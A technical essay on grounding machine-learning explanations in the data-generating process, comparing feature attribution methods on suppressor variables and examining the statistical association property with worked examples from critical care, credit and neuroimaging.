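# Grounding explanations of machine learning models in the data-generating process and domain knowledge

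## What an explanation of a model can be about

It is often unclear how a machine learning model that predicts well arrives at its predictions. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), also called interpretable machine learning, develops methods for describing such models in terms people can understand. Most of these methods produce a feature attribution, which scores the importance of each model input. An attribution can describe the model correctly and still mislead readers about the training data or the real-world process that produced them. Grounding an explanation means relating it, in a stated and checkable way, to something beyond the model's arithmetic: the distribution of the data, the causal mechanism behind them, the training that produced the model, or established domain knowledge.

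*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neural network that predicts what will happen to patients in critical care. Its inputs, called features, are patient characteristics such as age and pre-existing conditions, written $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_q)$. The target $y$ is what actually happens to the patient, for instance death, and the network computes a number $\hat{y} = f_\theta(x)$ to predict it. A learning algorithm uses the records of past patients to adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ until $\hat{y}$ is close to $y$, in the hope that it will also be close for patients outside those records.

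How close is close enough depends on a loss function, which measures how bad each error is. Statisticians call the function with the lowest expected loss an optimal predictor. If the loss is the squared error, the optimal predictor is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the average outcome among patients with features $x$. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) builds on this fact to argue that a well-trained model approximates a property of the data distribution, so studying the model can in principle teach us about the data. The individual weights inside the network usually don't correspond to anything in the hospital.

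### Function, distribution and mechanism

An explanation of the critical-care network may describe the function $f$, which exists once training ends and which anyone with access can query. It may instead describe the joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ of features and outcomes among patients, or the data-generating process, which is the real mechanism that produced those features and outcomes, including which variables cause which.

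Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate these objects by defining when a feature is irrelevant to each. Feature $j$ is irrelevant to the function if changing $x_j$ alone never changes $f(x)$, whatever the input. This definition does not depend on the data. There are several candidate definitions for the distribution. $X_j$ may be independent of $Y$, it may be independent of $Y$ given all the other features, or the best model without it may have as low an expected loss as the best model with it. The last definition depends on the loss and on the class of models allowed. $X_j$ is irrelevant to the mechanism if setting it to different values does not change the distribution of $Y$.

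Suppose the patient records contain readings from two thermometers that always agree, and patients with a fever are more likely to die. Suppose also that the network happens to have put all its weight on the first thermometer, and that nobody treats patients based on the readings.

| Sense of relevance | First thermometer | Second thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| The function depends on it | yes | no |
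| Associated with the outcome | yes | yes |
| Associated with the outcome, given all other features | no | no |
| The best achievable prediction needs it | no | no |
| Changing the reading changes the outcome | no | no |

All ten entries are correct. If one analyst reports that the first thermometer is important and another reports that it is unimportant, they may not disagree. Raskutti and colleagues therefore decline to call any one definition of importance correct, and they warn against benchmarking two methods against each other unless both target the same kind of irrelevance.

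The last row requires some causal vocabulary. On rainy days, more people carry umbrellas and traffic is heavier. Rain is a confounder, a common cause of a feature (umbrellas) and the target (congestion), so a model that predicts congestion from umbrellas will do fairly well. An intervention sets a variable to a value and cuts it off from its usual causes. For example, handing out umbrellas on a dry morning would not cause congestion, so $P(Y \mid X = x)$ differs from $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$. A collider is a variable with two causes, which become associated once we know its value. A car may fail to start because the tank is empty or because the battery is dead, and these faults are independent. But if the car won't start and the tank is full, the battery is probably dead. A model can likewise combine a collider with one of its causes to infer the other. This is how a suppressor variable, which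 has no association of its own with the target, can receive weight in a model.

Confounding is a practical matter in critical care, where doctors give a strong drug mainly to the sickest patients. If the records capture severity only partly, the network will tend to predict a higher risk for patients on the drug. The function does increase with the drug, and patients on the drug do die more often, but the drug may still save lives.

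### The main tools

The gradient $\partial f(x) / \partial x_j$ measures how fast the output changes as one feature moves slightly away from its value for a given patient. It requires only a differentiable model, but it describes the model's behavior only very close to that patient's values, so it can miss a dependence. For example, the function $x^2$ has a gradient of zero at $x = 0$, even though its value changes as $x$ moves away from zero in either direction.

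Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced a local method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME samples inputs near the patient's, obtains the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model with few terms to those predictions. Features with large coefficients count as important for that patient. The linear model is a surrogate for $f$ near that one point. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the sampling adds uncertainty, so a LIME explanation is itself an estimate.

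Permutation importance applies to a whole dataset. The analyst shuffles one column, say age, across patients, and records how much the model's error rises:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(X'_j, X_{-j}))] - \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(X))],$$

where $X'_j$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the others. Shuffling breaks the link between age and the outcome, but it also breaks the link between age and everything else in the record. The model may have to score a twenty-year-old with the medical history of an eighty-year-old.

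Partial dependence shows how a model's average output changes as one feature varies. To compute it for age, the analyst sets age to the same value $v$ for every patient in the data, averages the outputs, and repeats this for a range of values, which gives the curve $\mathbb{E}_{X_{-j}}[f(v, X_{-j})]$. A conditional version averages only over patients who are of age $v$. Freiesleben and colleagues give two conditions under which the ordinary curve matches a causal effect. The model must predict the conditional mean optimally, and the other features must satisfy the backdoor criterion, which roughly means that they account for all confounding and include no effects of the feature in question. Few applied studies can show that both conditions hold.

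A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to a prediction over all orders in which features can be revealed. Write $v(S)$ for the output we would expect knowing only the features in the set $S$. Then

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(q - |S| - 1)!}{q!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

If two conditions raise a risk score by 4 points together but not at all separately, whichever is revealed second receives all 4 points, so each averages 2 over the two orders. The formula does not specify how to compute $v(S)$ when some features are missing. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe this as the choice in their title, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, and think it should depend on the application.

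A counterfactual explanation gives an alternative input rather than scores. The alternative is close to the real input, but the model's output for it would be different. Methods typically find it by minimising $d(f(x'), y') + \lambda\, d(x, x')$ over alternatives $x'$, where $y'$ is the desired output and $\lambda$ weights the distance from $x$. For a refused loan, this input might be the same application with a higher salary.

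Researchers usually test an explanation by deleting, blurring or overwriting the features it ranks highest and measuring how far the model's score falls. A large fall counts as evidence that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the model computes, but not as evidence of much else. Haufe and colleagues object that accuracy also drops when analysts delete a feature that only helps the model remove noise from another, so an explanation can pass the test even if it highlights features unrelated to the target.

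Ewald and Bothmann (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, take a compatible view of importance scores for whole datasets. They conclude that results from different methods have different interpretations and give insight into the data-generating process only under certain conditions.

### What people want explanations for

Haufe and colleagues count three main uses that the literature claims for explanations. The first is diagnosing and correcting models and data. A radiologist may trust a cancer diagnosis more if she learns that it was based on the tissue she would have picked herself. In another case, researchers used explanations in working out that a watermark on the images revealed the answer. The second use is discovery, such as finding that a disease depends on an unsuspected interaction between genes. The third is choosing interventions. A customer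 rejected by a bank wants to know what to change, and a hospital may want to know which medication to change, which assumes that changing the input would affect the patient and not only the prediction.

Explanations also have different users. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) list end-users who seek trust, developers who need debugging tools and regulators who want accountability, and they object to using one name for all of this. According to their glossary, the field generally uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works. If so, two of the three advertised uses, discovery and intervention, are harder to justify because they concern the world.

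Haufe and colleagues go further, arguing that all three uses require information about the data-generating process. This seems too strong as a general rule for diagnosis. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know only which inputs the function depends on, and can find this out without any theory of the disease. Their argument is stronger when the diagnosis includes why the model uses an input. If a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex, querying the model will reveal it. But the developer needs to know how the data came about to tell whether the attribute carries information about work performance or the model uses it to subtract an irrelevant signal from another feature.

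### Faithful to what?

It is easier to agree that explanations should be faithful than to agree on whether they should be faithful to the model or to the data-generating process. Faithfulness to the data-generating process is much harder to test. Anyone who can query a fixed model can run perfectly controlled experiments on it by changing one input, holding the rest constant, and recording the output, as many times as necessary. Researchers can't do this with a patient, for example, because some confounders are unobserved and they can't see how the same patient would fare both with and without a drug.

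Freiesleben and colleagues start part of their argument from David Watson's 2022 work on this ambiguity. They agree with him that methods which respect the dependencies among features are faithful to the phenomenon. But he considers the resulting inferences causal, while they hold that without further assumptions such inferences reveal only associations. They seem to be right about this, since an ordinary supervised model learns from observed data alone. It can show, to use their example, that pupils with good marks in Portuguese tend to have good marks in mathematics, but not whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's mathematics.

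Their more influential proposal is to separate two purposes of analysing a model. A model audit checks the model itself, while scientific inference uses the model to learn about the phenomenon. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) adopts Sullivan's phrase for the second purpose, which is to gain understanding "with" the model rather than "of" it. An auditor is sceptical and checks the model against a standard, such as known answers or a legal norm, whereas a scientist is trusting because the model may have picked up something she does not know. An auditor may reasonably care how the model treats a combination of features that never occurs, since a fault there is still a fault, but for the scientist the same result is noise. A scientist should not trust a model until it has been through several rounds of audit.

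The distinction does not correspond exactly to the one between function and data. Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires a model's output to be statistically independent of a protected attribute. A model can violate it without receiving the attribute as an input, if other inputs carry the same information. Checking for parity is an audit, but it requires the data distribution. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method that needs no access to the model. It estimates attributions from only the data and predictions, so they can be faithful only to the data.

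Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that an auditor who seeks only fidelity to the model still has choices to make. They compare three published criteria. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict changes in the model's score when inputs change, so lower is better. Sufficiency is the loss of score when only the top-ranked features remain, so lower is better here too. Comprehensiveness is the loss of score when the top-ranked features are removed, so higher is better.

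Their test case has four features, all switched on, and a score of 20. Switching off each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The results for three rival explanations are as follows, with two features counted as top-ranked.

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first, second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
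| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second, third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third, fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation of the same model output scores best on each criterion. The first explanation reproduces the single-feature changes exactly, but its top two features alone support a score of only 1. This constructed case proves that reversals can happen but doesn't show how often they do. However, Shanklin and colleagues also cite reliability tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which metrics for image explanations did not measure a single notion of fidelity.

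They conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". All the criteria they examine check an explanation against the model's behaviour. The criteria differ in which altered inputs are compared with the original, which model responses count as favourable, and how the results are combined. A list of important features does not specify these choices, so it may mean that the output depends on those features, or that those features would be enough to produce it.

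The consequences show up in consumer credit. A US lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender scored. This looks like a simple requirement to be faithful to the model. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by Shapley values, computed against the profile of an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the omitted factors would have lowered the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either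 of the listed ones. If the entry for credit use was an error, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. Correcting one factor would leave the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of the notices favours comparing the applicant with someone near the approval threshold rather than someone comfortably above it. They find considerations on both sides about how to divide joint effects and leave that question open.

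## Features that improve prediction but are unrelated to the target

A model can depend heavily on a feature that has no association with the target. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model that receives both can adjust each reading for age and will predict better than a model that receives only blood pressure. Age alone, however, would not help predict the disease. Age is a suppressor variable in this example because it improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

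The same thing can happen wherever measurements share noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and also uses a noise probe from an unaffected region. An explanation may highlight both regions, and a neurologist might mistake the unaffected one for part of the disease. In photographs, lighting or weather can serve as the noise probe.

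Horst and colleagues wrote about suppressors in 1941, well before machine learning. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, note that later definitions partly contradict one another. Some include features that are informative on their own. The pure case, in which the suppressor is independent of the target, is enough to show the problem suppressors pose for explanations.

### Why the best model uses a suppressor

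Let $z$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the target be $y = z$. One device records $z$ together with some noise $\eta$, and a second device records only the noise:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

A model given only $x_2$ can do no better than chance. A model given only $x_1$ will make mistakes when the noise is large enough to hide $z$. But $x_1 - x_2 = z$, so the linear model with weights $(1, -1)$ is always right. Anyone who reads those weights as importance scores will conclude that the two features matter equally.

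The feature $x_1$ is a collider because the signal and the noise both affect it. The noise is independent of $z$ until we know $x_1$. If we know that $x_1 = 2$, we can infer that $z = 1$ from $x_2 = 1$, by the same reasoning as in the dead battery example.

The weights can also be far from equal. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) sets up the general version, with $x_1 = a_1 z + d_1 \eta$ and $x_2 = d_2 \eta$. Solving for the signal gives

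$$z = \frac{1}{a_1}\left(x_1 - \frac{d_1}{d_2}\, x_2\right),$$

so the weight on $x_2$ grows without limit as $d_2$ shrinks. The paper takes such examples to refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret.

Real devices rarely share all of their noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, therefore give each feature its own Gaussian noise and let the two noises correlate:

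$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} s_1^2 & c s_1 s_2 \\ c s_1 s_2 & s_2^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noises, $c$ is their correlation and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Given the class, the features follow a Gaussian distribution centred on $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$, with the same covariance in both classes. When we take the ratio of the two densities, the quadratic terms cancel, and the log-odds of the positive class become linear:

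$$\log \frac{P(Y = 1 \mid x)}{P(Y = -1 \mid x)} = 2\,(1, 0)\, \Sigma^{-1} x.$$

The first row of $\Sigma^{-1}$ is proportional to $(s_2^2, -c s_1 s_2)$. Dividing by $s_2^2$ gives weights in the ratio $1 : -c s_1/s_2$, and scaling them to unit length gives

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, \frac{c s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \left(1 + \left(\frac{c s_1}{s_2}\right)^2\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The best estimate of the noise in $x_1$, given $x_2$, is $(c s_1/s_2)\, x_2$. The optimal model subtracts this estimate from $x_1$ and predicts from the sign of the result. If the noises are uncorrelated, the estimate is zero and $x_2$ gets no weight.

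With $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The subtraction removes $c^2 = 64\%$ of the noise variance in $x_1$, reducing it from 0.8 to 0.288. A model that uses $x_1$ alone classifies about 87% of cases correctly, and adding the suppressor $x_2$ raises this to about 97%. The suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of $x_1$, the only informative feature.

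Wilming and colleagues also construct a case in which the suppressor's weight is about twice that of the informative feature, $x_1$. With $c = -0.8$, $s_1^2 = 1$ and $s_2^2 = 0.15$, the weights are about 0.90 for the suppressor and 0.44 for $x_1$. This difference depends on the units of measurement, so it is less alarming than it looks. Analysts often divide each feature by its standard deviation before comparing weights. In this two-feature problem, that makes the suppressor's weight $|c|\, s_1 / \sqrt{1 + s_1^2}$ times that of $x_1$. This ratio is always less than one, and in this example it is 0.57. Standardising can't bring it to zero unless the noises are uncorrelated. The suppressor's relative weight is less of a concern when $x_1$ has little noise or the suppressor shares little of that noise, because the ratio is then small.

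### What common methods report

Wilming and colleagues derive the results of a range of explanation methods for this problem. The table shows these results calculated for the first set of numbers, with a few formulas corrected. Scores for a single prediction are for the input $x = (1.5, 0.5)$, which arises when $z = 1$ and both noises equal 0.5. The model's output for this input is about 0.70, and a positive output means the positive class.

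| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Why $x_2$ gets this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 | The gradient of a linear model is its weights |
| LIME (up to a common factor) | 0.70 | −0.71 | The linear surrogate reproduces the linear model |
| Partial dependence (slope) | 0.70 | −0.71 | The average over $x_1$ ignores its link with $x_2$ |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | 1.05 | −0.36 | Weight times distance from the baseline |
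| Shapley, marginal | 1.05 | −0.36 | Weight times distance from the mean |
| Shapley, conditional | 0.75 | −0.06 | $x_2$ reveals how much of $x_1$ is noise |
| Counterfactual (required change) | −0.49 | +0.50 | The shortest path to the boundary changes both features |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 | Shuffling stops the noise from cancelling |
| Pixel flipping (weight set to zero) | 1.02 | 0.25 | Removal stops the noise from cancelling |
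| Conditional mean of the output | 0.81 | 0 | The output is unrelated to $x_2$ on average |
| Pattern | 0.91 | 0 | The output has no covariance with $x_2$ |

Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one. For a linear model, this gives $w_j (x_j - x'_j)$, where $x'$ is the baseline. The suppressor's score is therefore zero only if $x_2$ equals its baseline value. The counterfactual in the table is the nearest point on the decision boundary, about $(1.01, 1.00)$. Reaching it requires changing the suppressor slightly more than the informative feature, so a reader might wrongly infer that $x_2$ influences the class.

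Permutation importance is a useful case because it checks the model against real outcomes. Shuffling $x_2$ raises the squared error by $2\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$, or 0.51. Accuracy falls from 97% to 81%, below the 87% that a model trained without $x_2$ would achieve. The fixed model still subtracts 1.01 times $x_2$ from $x_1$, but the shuffled values are unrelated to the noise in $x_1$, so the subtraction adds noise.

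The example also supports the earlier objection to removal-based tests of faithfulness, such as pixel flipping. Setting $w_2$ to zero lowers the model's accuracy by ten points, so an explanation that ranks $x_2$ highly will pass. That is the right result if the test is meant to show what the model depends on. But because the explanation and the test both respond to the model's reliance on $x_2$, neither the agreement between them nor the drop in accuracy is evidence that $x_2$ is informative about the target.

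The Shapley rows differ because there is more than one way to fill in the features that have not yet been revealed. A marginal value function draws them independently of the revealed ones, while a conditional value function draws them as the data would have them, given the revealed ones. For a marginal Shapley value, $x_2$ simply contributes $w_2 x_2$. The conditional score for $x_2$ also depends on $x_1$:

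$$\phi_2 = \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(c^2\, h(x_1) - \frac{c s_1}{s_2}\, x_2\right),$$

where $h(x_1)$ is the expected noise in $x_1$ given its value. Suppose that $x_1$ is still 1.5 but $x_2$ is 0, its mean. The marginal score for $x_2$ is zero, yet the conditional score is about 0.12. Someone who knows only that $x_1 = 1.5$ will suspect that part of it is noise and will expect $x_2$ to be positive. Learning that $x_2$ is zero makes the high value of $x_1$ more credible, and half of that gain goes to $x_2$.

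A different value function changes the answer again. Lipovetsky and Conklin proposed in 2001 dividing up $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a linear model explains. If we fit a new model to each subset of features, $R^2$ is 0.56 for $x_1$ alone, zero for $x_2$ alone and 0.78 for both. The Shapley values are then 0.67 and 0.11, so the suppressor receives credit for the improvement. (The formula in Wilming and colleagues gives $x_2$ −0.11 because it keeps the weights at unit length instead of refitting them. With refitting, adding a feature can't lower $R^2$.) If we instead keep the full model and credit each feature with its weight times its correlation with the target, $x_2$ receives zero because its correlation is zero.

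Wilming and colleagues consider this last version suitable for their problem. Martin and Haufe caution that the zero holds only for that example and a specific approximation of the Shapley value.

Wilming and colleagues attribute the successes to the use of data. The methods that give $x_2$ a zero all use the correlations in the training set, while methods that query only the model can't distinguish a suppressor from any other feature with a weight. But the use of data doesn't fully explain the successes, because conditional Shapley values also use those correlations and still give $x_2$ a score. The successful methods all relate $x_2$ to the output or the target on its own, without holding $x_1$ fixed. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) does this too. It takes the standard deviation of the conditional mean in the table, and so also gives $x_2$ zero. Looking at one feature at a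 time avoids conditioning on the collider, but it creates a different problem when features matter only in combination.

### The statistical association property

A criterion follows naturally from these examples. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* proposed that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property (SAP) and ask it of the explanation method:

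$$e_j \text{ marks } x_j \text{ as important} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y,$$

where $e_j$ is the score for feature $j$ and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The reasoning behind it is that people who hear that a feature is important tend to assume that it is associated with the target, so a method whose scores invite that reading should make it true.

The SAP requires any feature with nonzero importance to be statistically associated with the target, but it doesn't require every associated feature to receive importance. A method that gave every feature a score of zero would therefore satisfy it. So would a method that highlights umbrellas in a model of traffic congestion, because rain is a confounder that makes umbrellas and congestion associated even though umbrellas don't cause congestion. Haufe and colleagues accept this and describe the property as necessary but not sufficient.

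Checking one explanation against the SAP is fairly easy. An analyst needs a labelled sample and a test of independence between each highlighted feature and the target, but no causal graph or access to the model. Finding an association supports the claim that the feature is informative in this population. If the test finds none, the feature may be a suppressor, or the sample may be too small.

Scores are harder to interpret when a suppressor is almost pure. Suppose the second device picks up a trace of the signal, so that $x_2 = 0.05 z + \eta_2$. Its correlation with the target is now about 0.07, which a sample of several thousand would normally reveal. The optimal weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.98, compared with 1 to −1.01 before. The model still uses $x_2$ almost entirely to cancel noise, and its weight has the opposite sign to its association with the target. Yet a gradient score for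 $x_2$, which violated the SAP before, now satisfies it. Wilming and colleagues concede that real suppressors will not always be perfectly uncorrelated with the target, and that the correct score is then unclear.

### Pattern, PatternGAM and PatternLocal

The first repair comes from brain imaging, where researchers fit linear models to recordings from many sensors and then want to know which sensors pick up the brain process of interest. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) contrasts two uses of these models. Someone who decodes brain signals to communicate with a patient mainly needs the decoding to work, and the model's weights serve that purpose well. But a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a cognitive function originates, and the weights can be misleading about that.

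Their proposal is to turn the model around. A backward model predicts the target from the features. A forward model describes how each feature arises from the signal that the backward model extracts, $x = a f(x) + \varepsilon$. The vector $a$, called the activation pattern, is large for features that carry the signal. For a linear model with a single output, it is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the output, which we obtain by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features:

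$$a \propto \mathrm{Cov}(x, f(x)) = \mathrm{Cov}(x, x)\, w.$$

In the worked example, the class contributes a variance of 1 to $x_1$ on top of the noise, so

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & 0.506 \\ 0.506 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.703 \\ -0.711 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.91 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero is exact. The second entry is $c s_1 s_2\, \alpha - s_2^2\, \alpha c s_1/s_2$, and the two terms cancel for any choice of $c$, $s_1$ and $s_2$. Through $x_1$, the output contains some of the noise that $x_2$ records, and the direct weight on $x_2$ removes precisely that amount. (Wilming and colleagues multiply by the covariance of the noise alone, which gives about 0.20 for $x_1$ and leaves the zero unchanged.)

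Neuroscientists now routinely use this calculation, which they call the "Haufe transformation". *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to models that predict behaviour from connections between brain regions, and averages the resulting patterns over 40 splits of the data. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, and reports only the size of each pattern because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as the class labels.

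Pattern gives $x_2$ a score of zero only if the model cancels the shared noise completely. Suppose that a penalty on large weights has left the model with weights of 1 and −0.5. The features' covariances with the output are then about 1.55 and 0.26, so the suppressor gets a positive score even though it is still unrelated to the target. An analyst can infer from this score that noise still leaks into the output, but the score violates the SAP. The connectivity study uses kernel ridge regression, which applies such a penalty, so a small pattern value there may come from incomplete cancellation.

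The other limit appears when the model fits well. If $w$ comes from ordinary least squares, then $\mathrm{Cov}(x, x)\, w$ equals $\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$ exactly, so an analyst could have computed the same numbers from the data without training a model. In the two-thermometer example, the network put all its weight on the first thermometer, but both thermometers have the same covariance with the network's output, so Pattern gives them equal scores. These scores describe well how the readings relate to the patients, but an auditor can't tell from them which thermometer the hospital must keep in working order.

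Generalised additive models have the same problem as linear models. They learn a curve for each feature and add up the results, and many people consider them interpretable because each curve can be inspected. For example, let $x_1 = y + d^2$ and $x_2 = d$, where $d$ is noise. The additive model $x_1 - x_2^2$ recovers $y$ exactly, but its curve for $x_2$ is pronounced even though $x_2$ is unrelated to $y$. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend activation patterns to this family with PatternGAM, which bases the importance of each feature on a generative model of that feature alone, rather than on its curve in the joint fit. Martin and Haufe summarise this and the related methods as refitting one feature at a time to the target.

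PatternLocal, introduced by Gjølbye and colleagues, extends the idea to individual predictions of any model. It begins with the weights $w$ of a linear surrogate from LIME or a similar method. It then weights the training examples by their closeness to the input being explained and computes the surrogate's output $\tilde{y} = w^\top x$ for each. A feature's score is its weighted covariance with $\tilde{y}$, divided by the weighted variance of $\tilde{y}$ plus a small constant for stability. Gjølbye and colleagues use the surrogate's output instead of the true labels because using the labels would give an explanation of the task, not the model.

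Their test case has three features. Let $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ be independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and let

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d, \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}(s_1 s_2).$$

The optimal classifier takes the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$. The gradient of this product at any input is $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ gets a nonzero weight whenever $s_1$ and $s_2$ differ. The weights always satisfy $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 0$, so the covariance of $x_3$ with the surrogate's output, $\mathrm{Var}(d)\,(w_1 - w_2 + w_3)$, is zero, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ keep their weights.

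This proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but the method uses covariances weighted towards the input, which can give different scores. Suppose that $d$ has variance 1 and that $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$ at the input, so the gradient is in the proportions 1 : 2 : 1. With the covariances of the whole dataset, the scores are 1 : 2 : 0, as in the proof. With weights from a Gaussian kernel of standard deviation 1, they are 7 : 11 : 2. As the kernel narrows further, the weighted features become nearly uncorrelated and equally variable, and the scores approach the gradient's proportions of 1 : 2 : 1. The method may therefore need a neighbourhood too wide to count as local in order to reveal the shared noise.

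Gjølbye and colleagues search for the width that best reproduces known answers on synthetic images, where PatternLocal usually beats the standard methods. An analyst with real data has no known answers to tune against. PatternLocal also requires enough training examples near the input, and features that mean the same thing in each example. Pixels meet this second condition in aligned medical scans but not in ordinary photographs.

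### Whether every use requires the association property

Haufe and colleagues maintain that diagnosis, scientific discovery and the choice of interventions all require the SAP. For diagnosis, they argue that a doctor who knows that a disease is unrelated to age may reject a model that is working perfectly because age is highlighted. She can use her knowledge to validate the model only if the highlighted features are ones her knowledge is about.

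An auditor still has good reasons to want an explanation to show the suppressor. In the worked example, the decision at $(1.5, 0.5)$ reverses if the recorded value of $x_2$ rises above 1.48, and anyone who can alter that record could reverse any of the model's decisions without changing $x_1$. Accuracy falls from 97% to 81% if the second device fails and produces unrelated readings with the same spread, or if the hospital moves the two devices to places where they no longer share noise. Two patients with identical values of $x_1$ can receive opposite predictions. People are accountable for this model behavior, and an explanation that gives $x_2$ a score of zero hides all of it.

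In reply, Haufe and colleagues question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor at all. In their example, $X_1 = Y - X_2$ and the best model adds the two features. Its output is exactly $Y$, which is independent of $X_2$. If $X_2$ changes in the world, $X_1$ changes by the opposite amount and the output stays the same.

That is correct for a change in the world, but not for a change in the record, such as one caused by a faulty sensor or a dishonest applicant. In that case $X_1$ stays fixed and the output moves one-for-one with $X_2$. The auditor's concern is therefore still valid, and an explanation used for this kind of diagnosis should violate the SAP. Haufe and colleagues themselves allow that a developer may want the full set of features a model uses, in order to remove the rest. Their point about the doctor is also still valid, but she needs an account of what age does in the model.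 A zero for age would spare her the wrong conclusion without giving her that account. Two numbers would serve her better, one for how much the model relies on the feature and one for the feature's association with the target. If she saw a permutation importance of 0.51 and no association with the target, she would at least have a reason to ask about noise.

Interventions are a weaker argument for the SAP than they seem. In the worked example, $x_1$ passes the test, but changing it would not change $z$, because $x_1$ is only a measurement. A feature can also fail the test even though it is what a doctor should change. Suppose the drug that goes mainly to the sickest patients lowers the risk of death from 60% to 40% in severe cases and from 30% to 10% in mild ones. If five in six treated patients and one in six untreated patients are severe cases, 35% of each group die. The drug then has no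 association with death, although it reduces every patient's risk by 20 percentage points. Such exact balance would be a coincidence, but an approximate balance could easily leave an association too weak to detect.

The most serious objection concerns discovery. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let the target be their product.

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Y = X_1 X_2$ |
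|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

Knowing only $X_1$ or only $X_2$ leaves the target equally likely to be 1 or −1, so each feature on its own is independent of the target, but together they determine it. Under the SAP, a method must not mark either feature as important. Pattern gives both a score of zero, because the covariance of $X_1$ with $X_1 X_2$ is the mean of $X_2$, which is zero. Permutation importance and Shapley values failed on the suppressor but give a more useful answer here. Permutation importance gives each feature a score of 2 under squared error, and Shapley values divide the prediction equally between them.

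This is awkward for the claim about discovery, because the example that Haufe and colleagues use to motivate discovery is a disease that depends on an unsuspected interaction between genes. An interaction of this form is what a researcher would most want a flexible model to find, since a search through one gene at a time would miss it. Martin and Haufe, who are also among the authors of the paper that defends the SAP, use a product of two features to argue that univariate importance is insufficient. (They print the example with features equal to 0 or 1. In that case $X_1$ does have an association with the target, and its univariate score is a quarter in one direction or the other, so the argument needs features equal to ±1.)

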